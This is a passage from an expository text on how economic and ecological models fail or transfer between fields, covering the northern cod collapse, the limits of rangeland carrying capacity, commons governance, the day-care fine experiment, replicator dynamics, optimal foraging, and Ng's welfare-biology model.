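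Biologists had criticized maximum sustained yield before 1982. In *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin argued that fishing for the maximum yield leaves few old fish, so a run of bad breeding years can ruin the stock. He also argued that a stock may consist of several breeding groups, and a catch that the whole stock can bear may wipe out the least productive group. Predators and their prey cannot all give their largest yield at once, and the concept leaves out the cost of catching the fish. In *Scientific advice on catch levels* (1973), Gulland and Boerema had already warned that sustainable yield is an inadequate guide when the biology is complex. One of their alternatives was the replacement yield, the catch that leaves the present stock unchanged.

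Even in the model, managers who fix the quota at 100 tonnes can wipe out the stock. Suppose a bad year cuts the stock from 500 tonnes to 450. A stock of 450 adds 99 tonnes a year, one less than the quota removes, so it keeps shrinking. It takes 25 years to fall to 400 tonnes and another 15 to fall to 250, and the last 250 tonnes disappear within five years. With a quota of 80 tonnes, the same stock would have recovered to about 724 tonnes, and it could have survived any shock that left more than 276.

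Managers can instead limit the share of the stock that boats take. Catching fish at a rate of 20 per cent a year also yields 100 tonnes from a stock of 500, but the catch falls when the stock does, so a stock of 450 recovers. This rule requires an estimate of the stock. If managers overestimate it by 40 per cent, the real rate is 28 per cent, and the stock settles at 300 tonnes with a catch of 84. If their estimate is twice the true figure, the real rate is 40 per cent, and the stock shrinks towards zero.

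Larkin's epitaph was premature as a prediction, but the rule did change. A 1995 United Nations agreement on fish that cross national boundaries treats the fishing rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield as a limit rather than a target.

### Northern cod

The cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign trawlers took most of that year's catch. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 miles and set out to rebuild the stock. The catch limit was 266,000 tonnes in 1988, and the closure of the fishery in 1992 eliminated 30,000 jobs, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*.

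Canada's rule was meant to be more cautious than maximum sustainable yield, which people sometimes blame for this collapse. The target was to catch roughly a sixth of the fish each year. The rule failed largely because there were far fewer fish than the scientists thought. By 1989 they had concluded that the fleet had been taking about twice the intended share. They advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes, but the government set 235,000.

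*Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways such errors lead to overfishing. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats and processing plants, and optimistic assessments lead managers to set the yearly catch limit too high.

One suspected source of the error is an assumption, also made in the fishery model, that a boat takes the same share of the stock however scarce the fish are. If that were true, the catch per boat would rise and fall in proportion to the stock. But cod gather in dense schools. If the stock halves and the remaining fish crowd into half the area, a trawler that can find them catches as much per hour as before. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) cautions that researchers have not checked some of the supposed lessons of the collapse,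 including this one, against data.

Another assumption was that about 18 per cent of adult cod die each year from causes other than fishing. In the department's current model, these natural deaths peaked around 1992–94 at a rate of 2.5, enough to kill about 92 per cent of the fish in a year. Scientists have disputed such estimates since the collapse. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, point out that assessors who blamed natural deaths had assumed that survey errors were independent from one age group to another. If a survey misses a large school one year, it undercounts every age at once, and the missing fish appear to have died. Unreported catches also look like natural deaths. Myers and his colleagues blamed fishing for the collapse. In the current model, both causes contributed, with fishing killing more adult cod than natural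 causes did through most of the 1950s to the 1980s.

The cod recovered slowly. In the logistic model above, a stock cut to five per cent of its capacity grows back to half its capacity about seven years after fishing stops, but the cod fishery stayed closed to most commercial fishing for 32 years. Capelin, the cod's main prey, collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its former numbers, so the sea may now support fewer cod.

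SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* gives the commercial quotas since the reopening as 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The estimated spawning stock has grown from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada now places it in its "Healthy Zone". The recovery is real, but part of the improved status comes from changes in how the stock is assessed. The stock left the "Critical Zone" in 2024 after scientists revised the model and the zone's boundary, although spawning biomass had been stable since 2016. The Healthy Zone now begins at roughly 475,000 tonnes, whereas managers in the early 1980s were aiming for 1.2 to 1.8 million. The old and new figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough. The department warns that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the biomass alone supports.

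Lowering the boundary is right if the sea's capacity has fallen. But a manager who lowers it whenever a stock fails to recover will eventually call any stock healthy. The department has also left out the tagging data since 2020, which conflicted with the surveys and catches. This made the estimates steadier, but nobody yet knows why fishermen are returning so few tags.

The campaign group Oceans North (2026) asked the government to keep total catches at 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. The government instead expects catches to rise by about 55 per cent. In the department's projections, the stock has a 44 per cent chance of shrinking by 2029 if catches rise by half, compared with 36 per cent without the rise. Whether that added risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement, which the model cannot settle. The recovery has not extended to the neighbouring cod stock off southern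 Newfoundland, which has been in the Critical Zone since 2000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada.

### Do assessments flatter the stock?

Scientists never see the true size of a fish stock, but they can see how later assessments revise earlier ones. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) examined these revisions for 230 stocks, most of them well documented and well managed. They compared the estimate for the final year of an earlier assessment with the latest assessment's estimate for that same year. Consecutive assessments typically differed by a factor of 1.4, much more than the uncertainty reported in each one.

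The original estimates of the average stock's size, relative to its historical maximum, were 11.5 per cent higher than the later ones. The error was worst for collapsed stocks, where it mattered most. After 14 years of revisions, the estimates for these stocks had halved, while those for stocks near their maximum had risen by 23 per cent. Because the estimate for the final year was the most inflated, a depleted stock often seemed to be recovering when it was not, which Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery.

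They also estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, 85 per cent more than the 13 that scientists recognise. This projection assumes that future revisions will resemble past ones.

Part of the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks could come from how Edgar and colleagues sorted them. Suppose two stocks are at 40 per cent of their maximum and the old assessments were right about both, but the latest ones mistakenly give 35 and 45. The first stock now counts as overfished, and its old estimate looks 14 per cent too high. The second counts as sustainable, and its old estimate looks 11 per cent too low. Edgar and colleagues found much the same pattern when they sorted stocks by their state five years before the final year, though they still took those figures from the latest assessment. Sorting cannot explain the average overestimate across all the stocks.

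*Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024), a commentary published with the study, agreed that current models overestimate productivity and recovery, and recommended basing decisions on the lower end of the range of estimates. For northern cod, this would mean using 423,000 tonnes instead of 542,000, which would cut a quota set in proportion to the estimate by 22 per cent. Pew's *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) reports that scientists do not agree on how common the bias is. Models can also underestimate stocks. FiskerForum (2026) reports that the body advising on north-east Atlantic mackerel raised its estimate of the stock, mostly because it changed its assumption about natural deaths. In 2025 the northern cod model was underestimating the spawning stock, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada.

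None of this shows that managing fisheries is futile. In 2020 Ray Hilborn and colleagues compiled assessments of stocks that supply about half the world's reported catch, and found that these stocks were increasing on average. Regions with less developed management had three times the fishing pressure and half the abundance of regions with more developed management. Edgar and colleagues' criticism applies to the assessments behind this result, but their latest figures also show the average stock rising from 35 per cent of its maximum in 2006 to 47 per cent in 2017. That rise came from the healthy stocks, while the overfished ones stayed low.

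### Counting cattle on dry land

Officials in Africa applied the idea of carrying capacity to herds. They inferred that a pasture can feed a fixed number of animals, that herders keep too many, and that removing some would restore the balance. In 1938 the colonial government of Kenya began forcing Kamba herders in Machakos to sell cattle, but it ended the compulsory sales after a crowd of Kamba walked to Nairobi to protest. Later governments also used the diagnosis of overgrazing for political ends. *Misunderstandings of Sahelian land use ecology* describes how governments in the Sahel treated it as scientific support for settling people in villages and restricting their movement.

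Ellis and Swift tested the idea in *Stability of African pastoral ecosystems* (1988), using nine years of research among the Ngisonyoka, a group of Turkana herders in north-west Kenya. In a good year, livestock ate only 10 to 12 per cent of what grew and numbered less than a quarter of what the land could theoretically feed. Rain, not grazing, determined how much grew. Rainfall had been at least a third below average in 13 of the previous 50 years. A two-year drought in 1979–80 killed 50 to 70 per cent of the livestock in parts of the district, but some herds were back to their old size four years after it ended.

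The case for reducing herds depends on what kills the animals. Suppose a drought kills 60 per cent of the goats, whatever the herd's size, and the herd then grows by 25 per cent a year. A herd of 10,000 falls to 4,000 and recovers in about four years. If officials cut the herd to 7,000 before the drought, it falls to 2,800 and takes almost six years to reach 10,000. But suppose the goats die because there is only enough fodder for 4,000. Then 4,000 survive whether or not officials cut the herd, and the owners who sold 3,000 goats before the drought have lost nothing.

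Ellis and Swift thought Turkana was mostly like the first case. They accepted that fewer animals leave more dry fodder for a drought, but termites and decay destroy much of it, and animals lose weight on what is left. The length of the drought therefore mattered more than the size of the herd. The Ngisonyoka survived by splitting their herds, moving into land they normally left empty, and sending some people away to find work or food. There was no famine in their territory, although the same years were disastrous elsewhere in Turkana. In February 1982, 80,000 of the district's 180,000 people were still receiving food aid.

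Ellis and Swift joined a debate that began in the early 1980s, and Vetter gives an introduction to it. In 1999 Andrew Illius and Tim O'Connor argued that even in very variable climates, herds depend on a few places that still have food in the dry season, such as river banks. The number of animals can be in balance with those places but out of balance with the wider pasture, and heavy grazing there does harm.

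Henrik von Wehrden and colleagues later compared 58 studies from around the world in *Global assessment of the non-equilibrium concept in rangelands* (2012). Away from water and other key resources, they found no degradation from grazing where the standard deviation of yearly rainfall was more than a third of its mean. Nearly all the damage was in places with steadier rain or near those resources. If yearly rainfall in Turkana roughly follows a bell curve, 13 such dry years in 50 imply a standard deviation of about half the mean, well above the threshold. Carrying-capacity rules are therefore reasonable in some pastures, but officials were wrong to apply them everywhere without checking how much rainfall varied.

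### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin combined a fixed carrying capacity with selfish users. A herder who adds a cow to a full pasture gets the whole gain but shares the loss with the other herders, so each keeps adding cows, much as boats keep joining the open-access fishery. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone. His subject was human population growth, but governments and development agencies applied the argument to land and concluded that shared resources need either private owners or state control.

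In dry Africa this meant attaching groups of herders to particular pieces of land, through group ranches and grazing blocks. Ellis and Swift describe the results as discouraging. Fixed boundaries are based on the assumption that each piece of land can support a steady herd, and they stop herders from moving when rain falls elsewhere.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users made their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, which ruled in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and then moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. She also described fisheries where such efforts had failed. The cases show that Hardin's outcome is not inevitable, but she did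 not choose them at random, so they cannot show how often users succeed.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested the argument in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Eight players repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid five cents per token, and a shared pool. If X is the total number of tokens in the pool, the group's gain from using it, in cents, is

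18X − 0.25X²

This has the same form as the yearly profit in the fishery model. The gain is largest when the players put in 36 tokens between them. If every player is selfish and calculates correctly, they put in 64 and get 40 per cent of that gain. The table shows the results for players with 25 tokens per round.

| Treatment | Share of the largest gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 21% | – |
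| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | – |
| Players can pay to fine each other, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, and the group chooses to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| One discussion, and the group chooses not to | 56% | – |

Without discussion, the players did worse than selfish calculators would. Talking helped although nobody could enforce a promise, which the selfish model cannot explain. Fines without discussion led the players to use the pool better, but the fees and fines cost them more than they gained, leaving them worse off than players without fines. The groups that chose to have fines did best, but they may have been more cooperative from the start, so their success does not measure the effect of choosing.

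Hardin's argument assumes that anyone may add animals and that the users make no agreements. The open-access fishery model needs the same domain assumption, and Hardin wrote in 1998 that he should have specified an "unmanaged" commons. With that restriction, his argument fits the northern cod fishery fairly well in the 1960s, when fleets from many countries competed for the same fish. It does not explain the later collapse, because by then Canada controlled most of the fishing grounds. Experiments with eight students in a room are also a poor guide to what thousands of strangers at sea will agree on.

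### A fine that increased lateness

Economic man does less of something when it costs more. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in ten private day-care centres in Haifa and reported the results in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children, so a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to charge ten shekels, about $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine.

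In the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level. It did not rise in the four centres without a fine. When the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, the number stayed at the higher level.

The failed assumption was that a fine changes only the price of being late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two other things it might change. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, but free to buy extra time once there was a fine. Or they may have feared a serious penalty, such as losing their place, until they learned from the small fine how little the centre would do. The second explanation is compatible with economic man, because the parents would only be responding to new information. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

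It is also a small experiment, with ten centres in one city, and has been little tested despite its fame. Some related evidence comes from Norway, where hospitals could fine local authorities that were slow to find care for elderly patients ready to leave. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues found in 2010 that patients stayed longer where the fines applied. But charges often work as economists expect. Ireland's tax of 15 cents on plastic bags, introduced in 2002, cut their use by about 90 per cent. An official therefore cannot assume that a small fine will backfire or that, if it does, removing it will restore the earlier behaviour.

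### How the rules went wrong

| Rule | What officials or managers inferred | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits for northern cod | A cautious share of the estimated stock is safe | The estimate of the stock, and a natural death rate treated as constant |
| Herd reduction in Turkana | Fewer animals will restore a balance | The balance, in a place where drought controls numbers |
| Private or state control of shared land | Users cannot restrain themselves | The assumption that users make no agreements |
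| Day-care fines | A higher price means fewer late parents | The assumption that nothing changes except the price |

In Turkana and on shared land, people applied a model where its assumptions didn't hold. They could have learned this beforehand by checking rainfall records and asking the users what rules they had, so a lack of data was not the main obstacle. Officials had read "this pasture has a carrying capacity" as a discovery about the land, when it was an assumption that had to be true for the model to apply.

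Treating an estimated constant as fixed is harder to avoid, because the constant may hold for years and then change. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* examines such changes in productivity, which it measures as the yearly change in a stock plus the catch. A stock that grows from 500 to 520 tonnes while boats take 80 has produced 100 tonnes. If it produces only 60 the next year, the same catch of 80 shrinks it by 20 tonnes. The parents' reluctance to be late was similarly steady until the fine changed it.

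A margin for error limits the damage from both mistakes. The quota of 80 tonnes in the earlier example reduces the catch by a fifth and protects the stock against losing half its fish. It also leaves more fish in the sea, which makes the 80 tonnes cheaper to catch. People who depend on the income from the other 20 tonnes will still object, but they are more likely to accept the cut if managers announce the rule before a bad year.

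### Policies that test the model

In the 1970s and 1980s, the ecologist C. S. Holling, the fisheries scientist Carl Walters and others developed adaptive management. Managers start with several models that fit past data, work out where their predictions differ, and choose a policy partly for what they can learn from it. They then measure the result and revise both the models and the policy.

With 20 boats, Gordon's and Schaefer's models of the fishery both predict a stock of 500 tonnes and a catch of 100. Managers can find out which model is right by changing the number of boats, but not from decades of records of a fleet of 20.

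| Boats | Schaefer's catch | Gordon's catch | Schaefer's stock | Gordon's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 84 | 75 | 700 | 625 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 28 | 84 | 117 | 300 | 417 |

Adding eight boats gives a clearer test, because the models' predicted catches differ by 33 tonnes instead of nine. It is also riskier, because the stock falls to 300 tonnes if Schaefer is right. The managers would have to wait more than one season to judge the policy, because it would look like a success at first under either model. The stock is still 500 tonnes when the extra boats arrive, so the catch initially jumps to 140 tonnes a year.

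In the cautious form of the method, managers change policy only for the usual reasons and learn from whatever happens. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has set hunting rules for mallard ducks this way since 1995. It began with four models, combining two views of whether hunting adds to natural deaths with two views of how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Each year it compares the models' predictions with the new count and gives more weight to the models that did better. The models in which crowding has a weak effect have predicted the counts better.

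A bolder form applies different policies in different places. In the 1980s, trawlers off north-west Australia were catching fewer of the most valuable fish, and Keith Sainsbury and his colleagues had four explanations. One was that the nets destroyed the sponges and other seabed life that these fish live among. Managers closed some areas to trawling and left another open. The valuable fish and the seabed life increased in the closed areas and declined in the open one, which supported this explanation. Managers then allowed trap fishing in part of the area.

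Such successes are rare. In 2007 Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management and found that most had never reached the stage of an experiment. He blamed the cost of monitoring, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to lead the work. Ethics also limits such experiments, because a test that goes badly harms the people who live with the policy. If officials take herders' animals and the model turns out to be wrong, the herders cannot easily rebuild their herds. A fleet can usually add boats if a trial allowed too few, but northern cod needed more than 30 years to recover after too many boats had fished them.

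## Taking a model from one field into the other

When managers vary the number of boats, they test a fishery model on the kind of system it was built for. Economists and ecologists also borrow models from each other. *When Ecology Needs Economics and Economics Needs Ecology* (Inkpen and DesRoches 2020) calls it a transfer when researchers in one discipline apply something from another, such as a model, to a problem of their own. A transfer shows how far the parallel between the two fields goes. If one equation describes both animals and people, its success with animals may or may not be a reason to trust it for people.

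### One equation for animals and traders

Recall the Hawk–Dove game, in which two fighters average minus five points each, a fighter takes all ten points from an animal that only displays, and two displaying animals average five each. Ignore who arrived first, and write xᵢ for the share of the population that uses strategy i, uᵢ for that strategy's average payoff, and ū for the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator dynamics is the equation

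dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

A strategy therefore spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average. Suppose 20 per cent of the animals fight. A fighter averages seven points, a displaying animal averages four, and the population averages 4.6. If each point adds one percentage point to an animal's yearly growth rate, the share of fighters rises at 0.48 percentage points a year. It stops rising when half the animals fight, because both strategies then average 2.5 points.

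In the biological interpretation, payoffs are offspring and animals inherit their strategies. Fighters become more common because they leave more young.

Now suppose the players are market traders who either bargain hard or give way, with the same payoffs. Each year every trader looks at one other trader, picked at random. If the other's strategy does better on average, the trader copies it with a probability of one per cent for each point of difference. When 20 per cent bargain hard, 16 per cent of all traders are soft bargainers looking at a hard one, and three per cent of those switch. The share of hard bargainers rises by 0.48 percentage points, as before, but through copying instead of births and deaths.

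In *Models of Mechanisms*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) examines three interpretations of the replicator equation as a model of learning. People may imitate others, repeat what has worked well for them in the past, or form beliefs about what others will do and choose the best reply. Under suitable assumptions, each kind of learning leads to the replicator equation or something close to it.

### The duck and the rabbit

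Grüne-Yanoff argues that the replicator equation nevertheless does not describe one mechanism that animals and people share. He compares it to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, which a German satirical weekly printed in 1892 under the question of which animals are most alike. The joke is that ducks and rabbits must be similar because one picture fits both. But we have to overlook the odd shape of the ears to see a rabbit, and the back of the head to see a duck. Similarly, people who use the equation overlook different things in each field.

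Traders have to recognise which strategy they or others are using before they can copy it, whereas an animal can inherit a strategy without recognising anything. A biologist can compare two animals by counting their young, but an economist who assumes that traders copy whoever is better off has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which many economists think is impossible. Traders who see only last week's earnings may also copy someone who was merely lucky. Modellers usually average out such mistakes.

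The choice of learning rule seems to me the most serious difference. If payoffs are numbers of offspring, a strategy naturally spreads in proportion to its payoff. An economist has to pick a rule that produces this result, and other rules are just as plausible. Suppose that every year all the traders adopt whatever would have been best against last year's mixture. If 20 per cent bargained hard last year, everyone bargains hard this year. Everyone then gives way next year and bargains hard again the year after. The balance of half and half is still an equilibrium, but this market never reaches it.

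Even a rule that leads to equilibrium may take too long to get there. The economist Joel Sobel joked that the long-run predictions of one belief-learning model matter only to cockroaches, since all other life would be extinct before the model reached equilibrium.

Biologists have used the equation successfully to explain sex ratios, fighting and cooperation. If Grüne-Yanoff is right, these successes are evidence about inheritance and reproduction, and give an economist almost no reason to expect traders to behave the same way. Only the mathematics transfers, and anyone who has shown that traders follow the equation can use every theorem biologists have proved about it.

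He may slightly overstate the difference when he says that the mechanisms share little or no causal structure. In all of them, whatever does better than average tends to become more common, and in the Hawk–Dove game any gradual process of that kind ends with half the population fighting. But an economist who relies on this still needs evidence from traders that they change gradually.

### Economic man among the animals

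Ecologists, in turn, have adapted economic man into the optimally foraging animal. In 1976 Eric Charnov published the best-known rule of optimal foraging theory, the marginal value theorem. It applies to animals that feed in patches, such as bushes, and use them up as they eat. An animal should leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls to its average rate for the whole habitat, including the time spent travelling between patches.

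Suppose a bush has 100 berries, and a bird finds the remaining ones at a rate of ten per cent a minute. In t minutes it eats 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) berries. If the next bush is five minutes away, the bird does best to leave after about 8.6 minutes, when its intake has fallen to 4.2 berries a minute. That is also its average intake over the visit and the flight. If the flight takes 20 minutes, the bird should stay about 15 minutes, until its intake has fallen to 2.2 berries a minute.

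The forager resembles economic man in what it must know as well as in what it wants. In *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, Stephens lists complete information among the model's assumptions. The animal recognises each type of patch on sight and learns nothing new while feeding.

The rule's qualitative predictions are fairly accurate. Animals generally prefer richer patches and stay longer in them. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task than in a Standard Intertemporal Choice Task* reports that all four monkeys stayed longer when moving on took more time. It also reports that they were less patient in the kind of test economists use, a choice between a reward now and a larger one later. So a measure of patience may not carry over from one task to another, even in the same animal.

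The exact predictions do much worse. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reviewed 26 studies that compared the time animals spent in patches with the predicted time. The results differed from the prediction in 23 of them, and in 19 the animals usually stayed longer than predicted. Some results were close, and in one experiment 11 of 12 starlings matched the prediction. But in another, bluegill sunfish stayed 4 to 157 per cent longer than predicted.

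Later experiments found much the same bias:

- In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, the best stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. Rats stayed too long in every condition, and increasingly so as a session went on.
- In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, every human participant stayed too long, by eight seconds on average, though they adjusted to richer and poorer surroundings in the predicted directions.
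- In *Reward Maximization Assessed Using a Sequential Patch Depletion Task*, rats stayed too long when travel delays were short but left too early when the delays were long.

Nonacs argues that if Charnov's rule were merely imprecise, animals would leave patches too early about as often as too late. A consistent bias suggests that the model omits something important, and he names predators, hunger and the search for mates. In his simulations, an animal has a five per cent chance of dying each time it moves between patches. A patch may also hide a predator, but the risk of meeting it falls from ten per cent in the first period to 3.7 per cent in the sixth, because a patch where the animal has not yet been attacked probably has no predator. Both the danger of moving and the falling risk within a patch favour staying, and the simulated animals that did best stayed longer than Charnov's rule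 predicts.

The bias towards staying too long may also arise partly because overstaying loses an animal little food. In the berry example, a bird that stays 3.4 minutes too long (12 minutes instead of 8.6) loses only three per cent of its intake, while one that leaves 3.4 minutes too early loses six per cent. A bird that cannot time its visits exactly therefore does better to err on the late side, and selection against staying slightly too long would be weak.

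Ecologists who explain the failed predictions this way still assume that the animal maximises something, but they change what it maximises, as economists do when they add a concern for fairness to economic man. Ecologists have an advantage because they can, in principle, measure survival and offspring independently of the animal's choices, while economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. But a biologist who picks the missing risk only after seeing how long the animals stayed has done little to test the explanation. Nonacs recommends specifying the predators, the animal's other activities and its likely hunger in advance.

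### Treating banks like species

In February 2008, seven months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Robert May, Simon Levin and George Sugihara published *Ecology for Bankers* in *Nature*. They compared the network of payments between American banks with networks of plants and the insects that pollinate them. In both, members with many links are connected mostly to members with few. Ecologists had reason to think this pattern helps a network survive disturbances, which raised the question of whether it does the same for banks.

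May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England took the comparison further in *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011). They used simple models in which banks lend to one another and hold some capital to absorb losses. When a bank fails, its lenders lose money and may fail too. They drew on May's result about large communities of stable species to warn that a system of individually prudent banks can be fragile.

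When banks spread their loans in the same way, each is safer against moderate losses, but a large loss can destroy them together. Suppose two banks each have $100 million in loans and $5 million of capital. One lends only to home buyers and the other only to shipping firms. If home loans lose 12 per cent of their value, the first bank fails and the second is unharmed. If each bank had instead split its loans equally between homes and shipping, each would lose $6 million and both would fail. With a loss of eight per cent, the mixed banks would each lose $4 million and survive, while the specialised home lender would still fail.

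Haldane and May used such reasoning to argue that regulators should look at the whole system as well as at single banks, and should require more capital from the banks whose failure would do the most harm. They compared these banks to the "super-spreaders" who infect many others in an epidemic.

One objection is that banks, unlike wolves, react to news of trouble elsewhere. A bank that hears a rumour may stop lending even to sound borrowers, and so cause the failures it fears. Haldane and May partly met this objection by including cash hoarding in their account. Banks may also try to get around regulation, which animals do not do with conservation plans. If a rule makes a loan more expensive to hold, a bank may move the loan to a company the rule does not cover.

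Ecosystems and banking systems also have different histories. The species in a forest have survived a very long process that removed many combinations that could not last. Haldane and May accepted that banking systems are much younger and that the surviving banks may simply be the largest. A government may rescue a bank because it is too big to fail, but species in a forest have no similar protection. The same pattern may therefore be a sign of stability in a forest but only a result of past government rescues in a banking system.

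The two fields also have different aims. Conservationists usually want every species to survive, but regulators may want a badly run bank to close, as long as its customers can still make payments. In a commentary published with the 2011 article, the physicist Neil Johnson warned that proposing policy by analogy is risky.

These objections are strong against the argument that banks need a certain structure because plants and pollinators have it, but much weaker against the example of the two banks, which relies only on bookkeeping. Losses reduce capital whether or not banks resemble species, and regulators can check the loans and capital in the banks' accounts. Researchers got a good question from ecology, but they need evidence from banks to answer it.

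Inkpen and DesRoches give another reason for exchange between the fields, one that does not depend on the fields being alike. Economists have mostly ignored nature and ecologists have mostly ignored people, and Inkpen and DesRoches treat both omissions as idealisations. These idealisations do harm wherever people and nature affect each other. Schaefer's growth law improved the economics of fishing because fleets catch fish, which does not require fleets to behave like fish.

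### Useful fictions

Paul Krugman worked on his models of industrial concentration for some time before discovering that he was using replicator dynamics. In *What Economists Can Learn From Evolutionary Theorists* (1996), he spoke to economists who hoped that evolutionary theory would free them from maximisation and equilibrium. He told them that biologists use both all the time.

His example is William Hamilton's model of frogs around a pond. A snake comes out of the water and eats the nearest frog. If there are two groups of frogs, each group is equally likely to be nearest, so a frog's chance of being eaten is one in eight in a group of four and one in 32 in a group of 16. Each frog is therefore safer in the larger group, and the equilibrium is a single crowd. Hamilton left out the steps by which frogs might have evolved this habit, because they would have complicated the argument without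 changing the point.

Krugman calls maximisation and equilibrium useful fictions, and thinks economists and biologists differ mainly in how they regard these fictions. Biologists know that evolution works by small steps, and they assume its end result as a shortcut. Some economists defend the same shortcut as a principle. When Krugman presented models in which firms moved to whichever region was doing better, critics asked why the firms did not foresee where industry would end up. He replied that foresight would make the models much harder and obscure the basic point.

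He also sees a reason for economists to be stricter. People are smarter than genes, and can jump to a completely different way of doing things if it benefits them. An economist who assumes that people miss a distant opportunity should therefore explain why they do not take it, though a biologist does not need to justify the same assumption about animals.

This is a sensible account of why both fields build such models, but it doesn't support their conclusions. As with Friedman's leaves, the fiction is harmless only if something brings the system close to the assumed state, and whether anything does has to be checked separately for frogs and for firms.

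### An economic model of suffering

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used both economic man and ecological equilibrium to work out whether wild animals enjoy more than they suffer. He began by observing that most animals have far more young than can survive. A bullfrog lays at least 6,000 eggs at a time. If the population is roughly stable, each female leaves on average only one daughter that survives to breed, so nearly all the rest must die early.

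He then treated evolution as a manager with a limited budget. An animal that succeeds in breeding enjoys an amount E, one that fails suffers an amount S, and there are n failures for every success. Ng made three assumptions about costs:

- Enjoyment and suffering both use up energy and other resources.
- Each additional unit of feeling costs more than the last.
- Suffering costs about as much as enjoyment.

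An animal tries harder the larger the gap between success and failure, which is E + S. Evolution therefore makes this sum as large as it can within a fixed budget. With C_E for the cost of one animal's enjoyment and C_S for the cost of one animal's suffering, the budget is

C_E + nC_S = constant

Suffering happens n times as often as enjoyment, so each addition to it costs n times as much. At the best allocation, the last unit of resources spent on either feeling widens the gap equally:

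nE′ = S′

Here E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering from devoting slightly more resources to one animal. Because returns diminish, S′ can be larger than E′ only if fewer resources go to each failure than to each success. Animals that are more likely to fail therefore suffer less when they do, relative to the enjoyment of success. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness".

He thought this fairness was incomplete. He concluded from a diagram of the cost curves that total suffering, nS, must exceed E whenever there are more failures than successes. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

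### The error

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, kept the budget and the condition nE′ = S′ but showed that diminishing returns are not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose the feeling produced by a cost C equals C raised to a power below one. The table gives the result for eight failures per success, with one animal's suffering as the unit.

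| Power | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the eight failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 512 | 8 |

Returns diminish in all three cases, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only in the first. With a power of 3/4, returns diminish so slowly that evolution puts almost the whole budget into enjoyment. Under the corrected condition, suffering exceeds enjoyment if the square of the cost function also has diminishing returns. The square of a power of 1/4 is a power of 1/2, which meets this condition, but the square of a power of 3/4 is a power of 3/2, which fails it because returns increase.

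Common experience suggests that a second helping gives less pleasure than the first, so Ng's original assumption had some appeal. Nobody has a comparable intuition about the square of the function. Groff and Ng therefore conclude that we cannot tell from the model whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

They also tried a logarithmic function, because people's perception of differences often follows one. For example, people notice a one-centimetre difference between short lines but not between long ones. Even with this function, whether suffering exceeds enjoyment depends on the size of the budget. With two failures per success, suffering is greater only if the average budget per animal, multiplied by a measure of how readily resources produce feeling, is above about 1.67. With eight failures, the threshold is about 1.39. Nobody has measured the budget or how readily it produces feeling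 in any animal.

The correction removes one argument for the view that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment, but it doesn't support the opposite view. It matters partly because several writers on wild animals had cited the 1995 result. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, Groff suspects the result influenced many people who never looked at the proof.

### Is it good biology?

Both versions share assumptions that a biologist may reject. One is that evolution can adjust the strength of suffering to how often it occurs. A newly hatched sea turtle will probably die soon, so under the model its suffering should be mild. But a turtle that survives may need its flippers for another 50 years, and a sense of pain that protects them could be a net advantage from the start. Selection cannot easily give strong pain only to the hatchlings that will live.

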